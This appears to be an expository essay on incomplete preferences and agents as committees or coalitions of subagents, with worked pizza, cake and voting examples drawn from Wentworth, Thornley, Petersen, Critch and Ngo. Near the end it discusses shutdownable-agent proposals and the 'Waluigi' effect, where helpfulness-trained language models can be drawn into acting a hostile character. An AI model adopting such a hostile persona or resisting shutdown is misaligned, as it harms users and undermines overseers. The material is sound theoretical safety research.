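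(P′ − M) + (M′ − P) > 2n

At least one bracket must then be greater than n. A single agent would therefore make at least one of the two trades from a small pizza to a large one with the other topping. A committee whose members care more about topping than size could refuse both trades, which a fixed penalty for switching can't explain.

### Hidden state

Preferences can also depend on how an agent reached its present situation. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston if he has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. A utility function defined only over cities can't represent this. Wentworth therefore splits New York into two states, "New York, reached from Washington" and "New York, reached from Philadelphia", which look identical from outside but differ in their hidden state. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other,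 so he never has to rank them.

Modelling this traveller's choices doesn't yet require a committee, because a single utility function fits them. It assigns 3 to New York via Washington, 2 to Boston and 1 to New York via Philadelphia.

Wentworth's main case, a financial market, is more convincing. Economists have found that a market does not in general behave like one large investor, even if nobody can exploit it. Its hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Suppose Ann keeps 80 per cent of her wealth in shares and Ben keeps 20 per cent. If Ann has 150 and Ben has 50, together they want 130 in shares. If Ben has 150 and Ann has 50, they want only 70, although prices and total wealth are the same. Which of them is richer may depend on how shares have performed. They would never agree to move from one distribution to the other, because one of them would lose wealth.

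The market can still accept an outside offer that would hurt Ann if Ben gains enough to compensate her. Unlike the two members who want different toppings, Ann and Ben are people we can find and question. Knowing how much each of them owns helps us predict what the market will do, while knowing only the total would not.

### A contract that removes the vetoes

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit the AI researcher Nate Soares with the counterargument. A market of traders who only swap goods may lack a utility function, but traders can also sign contracts, which would give the market one.

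Their example is a pizza that the two of them have to share.

| Utility to | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. We can't treat the missing preferences as ties, because mushroom would then equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, even though both of them prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences with this pattern strongly incomplete. The preferences of the agent with four pizzas aren't strongly incomplete, since utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 2 fit them if we assume that the agent doesn't swap between tied options.

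Now suppose they have a ¼ chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a ¾ chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so David expects ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5 and John expects ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 1 = 1.25.

They could agree in advance to drop both vetoes. That would help John a lot, but David would be worse off because he would yield more often than John. They can correct this with a random draw when they sign the agreement, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability ⅓.

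| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | ¼ | ¾ | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John drops his, David drops his with probability ⅓ | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The random contract keeps the chance of anchovy at ¾ and replaces the entire chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni. Both men gain, as they would with any utilities that put pepperoni above mushroom.

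If John gives up his veto and David keeps his, they always end up with anchovy. As David becomes more likely to drop his veto, the chance of anchovy falls smoothly from 1 to ¼, so it must equal ¾ at some point, which gives a suitable probability. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members of any strongly incomplete committee can gain in this way, provided the relevant trades have some chance of coming up. If the members keep signing contracts until nobody can gain from another, their committee ends up acting like a single expected utility maximiser.

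Which maximiser it becomes depends on how they bargain. Once John has given up his veto, both men gain if David's probability is anywhere between 1/6 and 2/3. At 1/6 David gets the whole benefit, and at 2/3 John does. Wentworth and Lorell also conclude that if a market has strongly incomplete preferences, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts and charging a fee.

The contract is less clearly an improvement by the pair's own incomplete preferences. If they start with mushroom, they now end up with anchovy, which they don't rank above mushroom. If they start with anchovy, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and they don't rank those two against each other. They never get something they jointly prefer in any single case, and only their overall chances are better. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that in cases with this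 structure the better overall chances should decide the matter. They reject a rival principle that lets an agent keep a gamble if it is certain not to end in an outcome the agent disprefers. Two people don't need this argument, since each calculates his own expected gain, but the case for the contract depends on it when there is one agent with gaps in its preferences.

### Keeping the contract

Suppose the draw requires David to drop his veto, the pizza is anchovy, and pepperoni is offered. David gets 2 if he keeps his word and 3 if he vetoes anyway. John faces the same temptation when the pizza is mushroom, since he gets 1 by keeping his word and 2 by breaking it. Like Ulysses' resolution to ignore the song, neither promise is credible. If nothing enforces the contract, both men use their vetoes in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and their payoffs return to 2.5 and 1.25.

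A commitment device would solve the problem, and so might repetition. Suppose they face the same situation every day, with a new draw each time, and go back to their vetoes for good after any breach. A breach gains either man 1 today and loses him 0.25 on every later day. They keep their word if

0.25 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 0.8. Patient partners can therefore do without a court, as long as each can see what the draw required of the other.

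It is harder to say what would enforce a contract between parts of a mind. Wentworth and Lorell treat contracts, precommitment and self-modification as interchangeable. They may be interchangeable for a program that can rewrite itself, but the experiments with deadlines and deposits suggest that people find it hard to bind themselves, even with outside help. Wentworth and Lorell also suggest that someone else, such as a designer, might choose the preferences beforehand, or that evolution or training might produce them. In that case no subagent has to keep a promise, because the finished system no longer has the veto.

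An outside designer would also remove an oddity that Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. Their subagents consider only the next trade when they vote, but the whole future when they sign the contract. If they looked ahead at every vote, they would sometimes want a pizza they don't like so that they could trade it away. For example, both men would want a mushroom pizza in a town full of vegetarians with sausage pizzas to exchange. They would value it less as the time left for trading ran out, or if they learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. The contract would then have to specify a policy for all these situations rather than just a ranking of pizzas.

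### One agent that looks ahead

The dispute matters for proposals to build artificial agents that accept shutdown, including Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). These proposals rely on the agent having no preference between some outcomes with different shutdown times, and contracts of this kind could give it such a preference.

Thornley, a philosopher, replied to Wentworth and Lorell that the loss is caused by the short-sighted rule of refusing any trade that is worse by one of the agent's rankings, not by gaps in the agent's preferences. For example, suppose a single agent has both John's and David's utility functions. It starts with mushroom and knows that it will be offered anchovy, then pepperoni if it accepts. The veto rule makes it refuse the anchovy, so it ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that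 another available strategy is better by both rankings.

Thornley instead has the agent compare whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another has an outcome at least as good by every ranking and better by at least one, then picks freely among the rest. Here it can end up with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. Pepperoni beats mushroom by both rankings, so the agent rules out mushroom and accepts the first trade. It may then keep the anchovy or trade it for pepperoni. This avoids the dominated strategy without the agent acquiring a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

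Wentworth objected that agents usually don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can treat uncertain offers as gambles. Suppose an agent that trades mushroom for anchovy will then be offered pepperoni with probability r, and plans to take it. Accepting the anchovy is worth 3 − r by David's ranking and 1 + 2r by John's, while keeping the mushroom is worth 1 and 2. If r is above ½, accepting is better by both rankings, so the agent accepts. If r is below ½, the rankings disagree, and refusing is not a mistake by the agent's own standards. An agent that is unaware that pepperoni might follow can miss out on it, but for the same reason it won't see any need to change its preferences.

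This is a good answer for one agent with two rankings, but it doesn't help two people. John knows that once they have anchovy, David will veto the pepperoni, so John vetoes the anchovy. They stay with mushroom even though both can see the whole sequence in advance. A system that keeps getting stuck like this, despite foreseeing the sequence, behaves like a group whose members can't rely on each other. That would be better evidence of subagents than a gap in its preferences.

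Sami Petersen turned Thornley's reply into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He builds on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule discards any option worse than another available one, and then any option the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one. If an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and can't compare A with C, it chooses A. Petersen applies a version of this rule to plans, and adds that when several plans are acceptable, the agent must not pick one that was already worse than another at an earlier stage.

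He proves that an agent with this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, but they must not contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. The result covers sophisticated and resolute agents, and also naive agents as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Naivety harmed Hammond's potential addict because her preferences changed, whereas Petersen's agent correctly expects its preferences to stay the same.

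### Do the gaps close anyway?

An agent might avoid every dominated strategy and still lose the gaps in its preferences as it acts. Petersen illustrates the worry with a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, just as we could if it preferred hay. He argues that this is harmless because the mule picked its plan arbitrarily and could equally well have picked the water, so following the plan doesn't show that it ever preferred one to the other.

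Wentworth replied that what an agent does matters more than what it could have chosen. If it settles on a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, the gaps in them have still closed, just earlier. Petersen answered that the gap affects behaviour before the choice, because the agent doesn't mind which of the acceptable outcomes becomes more likely. The disagreement is partly about purpose. The gap matters when offering a mule a small reward to change direction before it sets out, but not when predicting what it will do once it is on its way.

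An unforeseen choice can restrict the agent further. Suppose our agent with two rankings turns down pepperoni for anchovy, then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap the anchovy for mushroom. It has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, but mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it turned down, so Petersen's rule makes it keep the anchovy. To an observer, it now seems to prefer anchovy to mushroom.

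Petersen proves that this effect has a limit if the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to none outside it. For example, an agent might choose among pizzas that come in five sizes, each with one of three toppings. It prefers larger pizzas to smaller ones with the same topping, but can't compare pizzas with different toppings. Its past choices may force it to refuse some of the smaller pizzas, but it will always be free to choose among the largest pizzas of each topping. John and David's pizzas don't fall into such groups, because the pair can compare cheese with both mushroom and anchovy but can't compare mushroom with anchovy. So the theorem sets no limit on how far their gaps could close.

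### Costly contracts and hidden preferences

Even if a contract would help, the members may not sign it. The random contract is worth 0.25 to each man, so neither will sign if his share of the work of drafting and enforcing it outweighs that gain. A large committee whose members face many kinds of trade might need many such clauses.

Private information is a deeper obstacle. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each keep secret what an item is worth to them. They showed that if it is uncertain whether both can gain from a sale, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can ensure that a sale happens whenever both would gain. Each has a reason to misstate the item's value to get a better price, so some worthwhile sales fail.

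John and David can avoid part of this problem. As long as they know each other's rankings, both gain when David's probability is ⅓, however strongly either of them feels. But suppose David isn't sure that John prefers mushroom to anchovy. If John secretly prefers anchovy, he would accept that trade without a contract, and David would always end up with anchovy, worth 3. Signing would give David only 2.75, because he would be making a concession to remove an objection John never had. If John's objection is genuine, signing raises David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.75. David therefore signs only if he thinks the objection is at least 50% likely to be genuine. Otherwise there is no contract, even if John is honest, and both keep their vetoes.

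Whether this applies to a person depends on whether one part of her can hide its preferences from another. If the parts share all their information, hidden preferences can't explain why they fail to agree, so a defender of the veto committee has to argue that agreements between the parts are hard to enforce.

### Members who disagree about the facts

So far John and David have agreed about the chances. Suppose instead that John puts the chance of starting with mushroom at ⅔, while David still puts it at ¼. John now expects to give way more often than David, so he won't give up his veto unless David is certain to give up his. David won't agree to give up his veto with a probability above ⅔. If John dropped his veto only some of the time, both limits would shrink in proportion, so they can't agree on any contract of this kind.

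Because they disagree about the facts, they can also bet. If they have something else to trade with, David could promise John 2 units of utility if the pizza starts as mushroom, and John could promise David 2 if it starts as anchovy. John expects to gain ⅔ from the bet, which is more than the 4/9 he would expect to lose under the old contract with David's probability at ⅓. David expects to gain from both the bet and the contract, so they can both sign a contract that includes the bet.

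Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had already analysed this kind of bargain. Two players with different aims and beliefs build one machine to act for both of them. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, so that neither could gain without the other losing, each judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine always picks the action that maximises

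w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here P₁ is the probability that player 1's beliefs assigned to the machine's observations so far, given its actions. E₁ is the utility player 1 would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for player 2.

The machine's priorities therefore shift towards whichever player predicted its observations better. Suppose two players start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If the event happens, their weights are multiplied by those probabilities to give 0.45 and 0.15, so their shares of influence become 0.75 and 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the products are 0.05 and 0.35, and the shares become 0.125 and 0.875. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and John Harsanyi's theorem on adding up utilities covers this case.

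In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensor, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. It gives Alice everything only if her weight is at least ⅔, and gives Bob everything only if her weight is at most ⅓, so it would have to change the weights after seeing the colour.

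Both players welcome the deal only because at least one of them is wrong. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, each player gets 15 on average, less than from the equal split. Critch assumes that the players know each other's opinions in full and still disagree. He calls this assumption critical. It is also demanding, because Alice might reasonably take Bob's confidence as a sign that he knows something about the sensor. The loser would also want to reprogram the robot as soon as it saw the colour, so the bargain holds only if something prevents that, as with David's anchovy.

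Alice also has a reason to lie about her forecast. Suppose she tells the robot that red and green are equally likely, and Bob reports honestly. If the cake looks red, the products are 0.25 for her and 0.05 for him, so she has 83 per cent of the influence and still gets the whole cake. If it looks green, the products are 0.25 and 0.45, so she has 36 per cent of the influence, just enough for the robot to split the cake. Based on her real beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18 based on his. Critch leaves open the problems of honest reporting and fairness. Fairness is a problem because a machine that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal.

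Applied to one mind, the theorem describes a person whose values shift in response to evidence about facts. A subagent that keeps predicting well gains influence over what she wants as well as what she believes. Critch points out that the same policy is best for a single imaginary agent who is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world player 1 is right about both the facts and what to aim for, and in the other player 2 is. He suggests that to someone who works roughly like this, a shift of influence might feel like finding the answer to a moral question. An observer who saw only her actions couldn't tell whether two subagents had settled a bet or one agent had changed her mind about what was right.

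The theorem also clarifies the dispute between Wentworth and Petersen. Suppose an agent with several utility functions and one set of beliefs foresees every choice it will face and can randomise among its plans. Any plan that isn't dominated then maximises some fixed weighted sum of those utility functions. Once the agent settles on such a plan, everything it does is something a single expected utility maximiser with those weights could also do. To find out whether its preferences still have gaps, we would have to run it again from the start or give it a choice it hadn't planned for.

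## From 2024: agents as coalitions

Wentworth and Lorell expect that a committee whose members can sign contracts will become a single expected utility maximiser. Other AI researchers think that capable agents stay divided. They see intelligence as made up of subagents that cooperate and compete, each made up of smaller subagents, and they think a good theory should describe every level in the same terms. Minsky had already proposed agencies within agencies, but without a mathematical theory of them.

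### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit observes that agents often consist of other agents, as a company consists of departments and a state of its citizens. He counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict its behaviour, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Most companies easily meet this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre is unlikely to. Kulveit is interested in systems where both the whole and its parts meet it.

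Kulveit wants a mathematical theory in which the whole is the same kind of object as its parts. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent and can't join a larger group. The theory's objects must also have something like beliefs and goals, and it must be able to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company that gains power at the expense of its employees. Kulveit compares the present state of knowledge to the time before game theory, when people knew a lot about conflict from war, gambling and board games but had no common mathematics for it. He would eventually like to define what it means for a person to be kind to her own parts instead of suppressing them.

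A commenter on his post suggested a test for when a group acts as one agent. A decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two people can each pick heads, pick tails or toss a coin, and both toss. The first person's decision passes the test. She might want the two results to match, and believe that the other person will toss if she does but will otherwise pick the opposite of her choice. Tossing then gives her a ½ chance of a match, while picking a side gives her none. The same reasoning works for the second person. But the pair fails the test. Tossing makes all four results equally likely, and they could have picked whichever result a joint goal favoured, so tossing is never their single best choice. If both had picked heads, the pair would have passed. The test is very permissive, since we can invent a goal to fit almost any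 definite choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the cakes

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, calls his proposal coalitional agency. It begins with an objection to the standard account of how agents combine. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group that, like each of its members, maximises expected utility. He proved that if the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

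The proof rests on the fact that only the members' expected utilities can matter to such a group. Let f(a, b) be the group's utility when its two members get a and b. A fair coin toss between an outcome worth (1, 0) and one worth (0, 1) gives each member an expected ½, so the group must value the toss as much as a certain ½ for each. As an expected utility maximiser, it also values the toss at the average of the two outcomes. Therefore

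f(½, ½) = ½ f(1, 0) + ½ f(0, 1)

The same holds for every other lottery, and only weighted sums (plus a constant) satisfy all these equations. If the group cared about equality between its members, the left side would have to be larger than the right.

In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. They merge into one agent that weights Alice's utility by w and Bob's by 1 − w. The new agent gives every cake to Alice if w is above ½ and to Bob if w is below ½. At exactly ½ it is indifferent, so the smallest bribe could make it give everything to either. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose utility to adopt, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its results. They would therefore have to toss before merging, and the loser would then have a good reason to back out.

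Ngo objects that such an agent can't value fairness between the two people it came from. He adds that Alice and Bob can learn each other's utilities only by asking, so each gains by lying, and that whoever gets no cake has a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo takes these points as evidence that expected utility theory wrongly describes what a group of agents would become, though economists might treat them as practical problems.

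### Why an efficient merger is a weighted sum

Several readers defended the standard account, one of them by considering the set of all possible mergers. Each merger is a point on a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because they can toss coins to choose between mergers, the set of points is convex. An efficient merger lies on the set's outer edge, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and the merger maximises the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. The merged agent needs no lottery if the edge is curved at that point, but if the edge is straight, as it is with the cakes, Alice and Bob may need one to settle where along it they end up.

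The all-or-nothing result comes from the linear utilities, not from adding them up. If ten cakes were shared and each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they received, equal weights would give them five each, and a weight of 0.6 for Alice would give her about 6.9.

Another reader replied that people with linear utilities should welcome the gamble. Suppose Alice and Bob will have 12 units of money. One person's cakes will cost 1 unit each and the other's will cost 2, but they don't yet know whose will be cheaper, and the chances are equal. If they split the money equally, one gets 6 cakes and the other gets 3, so each expects 4.5. A merged agent that weights their utilities equally spends everything on the person with the cheaper cakes. Each then has an even chance of 12 cakes and expects 6, so both should agree to merge. If this seems unfair to us, it may be because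 we would hate to end up with nothing, which would mean our own utility is not linear.

Ngo accepted these points but answered that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Suppose Alice convinces Bob that her cakes will cost twice as much as his. He might agree to give her a weight of ⅔, so that money spent on either of them counts equally. If her cakes turn out to cost the same as his, the merged agent will buy cakes only for her. Even if both are honest, the person with the expensive cakes would rather leave the coalition once the prices are known.

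Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether commitments bind. If they do, and Alice and Bob know each other's utilities, the two can agree in advance on any efficient merger, including one they both consider fair. If commitments don't bind, a promise of 12 cakes is worth little to the person relying on it. Even binding agreements would not stop people from lying before they sign, so part of Ngo's argument would still hold.

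His earlier post *Coalitional agency* (2024) raises the same problem for parts of one mind. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation well enough to protect themselves. A simple goal can then keep influence that it secured early, much as childhood goals still affect an adult. But he asks what would make agreements between subagents binding without outside enforcement. Later versions of the agent may find that an earlier promise was foolish. He imagines a medieval believer whose chief goal is to get his soul to heaven, and who then learns that souls and heaven do not exist. Even if the believer still wanted to honor that goal, it isn't clear what he would have to do.

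Ngo tentatively answers that an agent who breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the commitments it makes now. This is close to Ainslie's idea that a lapse sets a precedent, and it has the same weakness if the agent can already predict its future selves.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

Ngo finds support in the work of Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom, which Gul and Pesendorfer applied to menus: mixing two options with the same chance of a third must not change which one an agent prefers. Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston more strongly, and Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California that he would love. Some illustrative utilities are:

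| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| California if he gets the job (worth 1 and 10), otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| California if he gets the job, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

Garrabrant's couple maximise the product of their expected utilities, which favours whoever would otherwise have little. They choose Boston when there is no chance of California, but when there is, they make Atlanta their second choice because Bob already does so well if he gets the job. A couple who maximised the sum would prefer Boston to Atlanta in both cases.

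Suppose the job falls through and someone offers to let them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they are following the plan they chose in advance. Yet Bob now wants Boston, and they would choose it if they redid the calculation without California. So this alternative to expected utility also depends on Bob keeping his word.

A critic objected that Bob could compensate Alice. If he could transfer 2.5 units to her in return for moving to Boston, she would have 3.5 and he would have 1.5, and both would be better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant replied that he chose such a large decision because full compensation is probably impossible. That assumption is fair for a marriage, and perhaps for parts of a mind, which have no obvious currency.

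The couple's plan also doesn't look irrational by itself, because an expected utility maximiser who gave Alice a weight of 0.7 and Bob 0.3 would make the same plan. An observer can see the violation of independence only by comparing the plan with what the couple would have done without the chance of California, when they would have given Alice less weight.

### Markets, auctions and votes

If subagents can't rely on honesty or promises, Ngo thinks they should bargain over how to make decisions instead of the decisions themselves. A method can cover situations nobody foresaw. He wants methods that are incentive-compatible, meaning each participant does best by following them. His example is "I cut, you choose", where Alice divides a cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers. She can guarantee herself half the cake's value by cutting it into two pieces she values equally.

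Even this method doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice likes both equally but knows that Bob only likes chocolate. If she puts slightly more than half the chocolate on one plate and everything else on the other, Bob takes the first plate and she gets nearly three-quarters of the cake. A subagent that knows the others' preferences well might exploit them in the same way.

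Ngo combines these ideas with active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes the brain as a hierarchy that constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. A goal is then a prediction that resists revision. For example, if someone keeps predicting that her hand will hold a cup, she reaches for it. Ngo likes that the theory treats beliefs and goals as one kind of thing, but objects that it leaves out strategic interaction between conflicting goals. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within the hierarchy and proposes a different mechanism for each kind of disagreement.

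To combine the subagents' beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Suppose one subagent thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 and another thinks it is 0.3. If the agent averages their reports, the first can raise the result from 0.5 to 0.65 by claiming to be certain. In a market, it could buy shares that pay 1 if it rains. It would expect to gain 0.1 per share at a price of 0.6 but lose 0.1 at a price of 0.8, so it expects to lose money by exaggerating. But if the agent also uses the price to decide what to do, a subagent might accept that loss to influence the decision.

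Actions need a different mechanism, because a complex plan works only if one subagent controls all its steps. Ngo suggests an auction, drawing on a framework by Abram Demski and colleagues. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner receives whatever reward the plan brings. A subagent that expects a reward of 6 won't bid 9, since it would expect to lose 3. But if it knows that no rival will bid more than 4, it can win by bidding slightly over 4. The auction therefore discourages overconfidence without necessarily revealing what each subagent expects.

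Values are harder, because nothing that happens later can show which value was right. Here Ngo favours random ballot voting, which he takes from Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's work on moral uncertainty. Each subagent votes, and the agent draws one vote at random and follows it. A vote matters only if the agent draws it, so a subagent has no reason to vote for anything but its favourite.

Random ballots also encourage compromise. Suppose two subagents have equal votes, and each one's favourite option is worth 10 to itself and 0 to the other. Each expects 5, so both would agree to vote for an option worth 7 to each. But bargaining again gives subagents an incentive to be difficult. If the first threatens to vote for an option worth 9 to itself and −6 to the other, the other expects only 2 and might accept a compromise worth 3 to it. Ngo acknowledges that the method doesn't resist threats.

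Ngo conjectures that ideal bargainers would often settle on a system much like this one, but nobody has proved it. An agent built that way would still have beliefs, given by its market prices, and goals, given by the result of its votes. Ngo cites Critch's negotiable reinforcement learning, in which agents with different beliefs bet their influence on who is right. That result assumes honest reports and an agreement that holds, so it supports betting more than the claim that bargainers would choose mechanisms that reward honesty. Ngo describes his work as vague and tentative.

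### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a more precise theory. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treats the outcomes with high probability as the ones the agent favours. Agent i's utility from outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), where Pᵢ(o) is the probability it gives that outcome. The paper uses this measure because language models are trained to maximise the log probability of text.

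Agents combine by weighted logarithmic pooling. The pool multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, after raising each to the power of that member's weight βᵢ, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

An agent's welfare gain from joining is

Δᵢ = (average of log Pᵢ when P generates the outcomes) − (average of log Pᵢ when Pᵢ generates them)

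Suppose two parts of a person are planning the evening. Both strongly favour staying in, but one sometimes wants to go to the cinema and the other to the pub. With equal weights, one of Lee and colleagues' constructions gives:

| Outcome | Part 1 | Part 2 | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Cinema | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
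| Pub | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

With natural logarithms, each part's average utility is −0.333 alone and −0.204 in the logarithmic pool, a gain of about 0.13. Each gives up most of its own outing but also avoids most of the other's, and they stay in more often. Under a simple average, each part's utility falls to −0.561, because it gets the other's outing about once in twenty evenings. Lee and colleagues prove that a simple average cannot help one member without hurting another. They compare it to choosing a dictator at random, which is how Ngo's random ballot works if the voters don't bargain first.

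With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't help everyone either. If agent i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the welfare gain becomes

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ))

An agent therefore gains only if the pool makes its favourite outcome more likely than the agent does. If both agents favour the same outcome, at most one can gain, because x always lies between x₁ and x₂. For example, if they give the first outcome 0.6 and 0.9, the pool gives it 0.79, so the first agent gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. A third outcome makes mutual gain possible because both agents can move probability from outcomes they disagree about to a shared favourite.

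The theory meets Kulveit's first demand, since a pool of distributions is itself a distribution. Replacing any member with subagents that pool to the same distribution leaves the whole unchanged. But Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. They also show that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain.

It is less clear that the measure captures what an agent wants. Part 1 would do best by its own standard if it stayed in every evening, which would give it log 0.899 = −0.106. It does worse on its own only because the theory makes it act at random according to P₁, so some of its gain from the pool comes from no longer acting this way. An agent that already chose the outcome it rated best could never gain from joining.

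The theory also doesn't address much of what made Ngo dissatisfied with Harsanyi. The pool adds up its members' utilities with fixed weights, as Harsanyi's group does, although it favours better outcomes without always choosing the best. Its members don't lie, bargain or break agreements.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to an effect that some users of language models have reported. After developers train a model to be helpful, it can become easier to make it act out a hostile character. The friendly character's nickname is Luigi and the hostile one's is Waluigi, after two Nintendo characters.

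Their theorem concerns a model whose distribution is a pool of several components. If Luigi's weight rises but the pool's overall behaviour must stay almost the same, his extra influence has to be cancelled. Either other components that pull in his direction lose weight, or components that pull against him gain it. For example, suppose Luigi gives a helpful answer with probability 0.9, Waluigi with probability 0.1, and a neutral component with probability 0.5. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the pool is helpful half the time. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.4 and the pool must not change, Waluigi's weight must also rise to 0.4 and the neutral component's must fall to 0.2.

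But developers train a model to change its behaviour. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.4 and Waluigi's stays at 0.3, the pool gives a helpful answer 55 per cent of the time, and no other subagent has to offset Luigi's increase. The theorem applies only when the permitted change in behaviour is small compared with the change in Luigi's weight. Lee and colleagues justify this limit partly by noting that developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier version during training.

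They also state a special case in which Waluigi is the only hostile component and no other component loses weight. This case can't occur when the limit is tight enough to force Waluigi's weight up. The weights must add up to 1, so if Luigi's weight rises and none of the remaining components loses weight, Waluigi's weight has to fall. The general theorem still holds, but it needs another component, such as the neutral one, to lose weight as Luigi's and Waluigi's rise.

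A second theorem compares two ways of making harmful outcomes less likely when the model may change only by a fixed small amount. Bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it reduces their probability more, to first order, than strengthening the friendly one alone. Whether this would work on a real model depends on whether the model contains anything like these components. Lee and colleagues say that "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names, and that the components in their theory need not correspond to a recognisable character or circuit.

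### Looking for subagents in a trained network

The fact that a network's output can be divided into subagents is not evidence that the network contains any. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents. For instance, if two subagents give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their pool with equal weights gives it 0.5, and so does the pool of two subagents that give it 0.6 and 0.4. Many networks add up numbers just before converting them to probabilities, and each way of splitting that sum gives another set of subagents.

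Better evidence would come from parts that researchers could identify separately and then use to make predictions. Suppose they found one component that seemed to favour saving and another that seemed to favour spending, using only choices where only one of them had something at stake. Dividing the network this way would help explain its behaviour if the two components together predicted its choices when they conflicted, and did so better than an equally complex model with one utility function. Switching off the spending component should then make the network more patient without affecting unrelated choices. To support Ngo's stronger claim, a component would also have to respond strategically to the others, for example by exaggerating when it expected to be outvoted, which a fixed weighted sum would never do.

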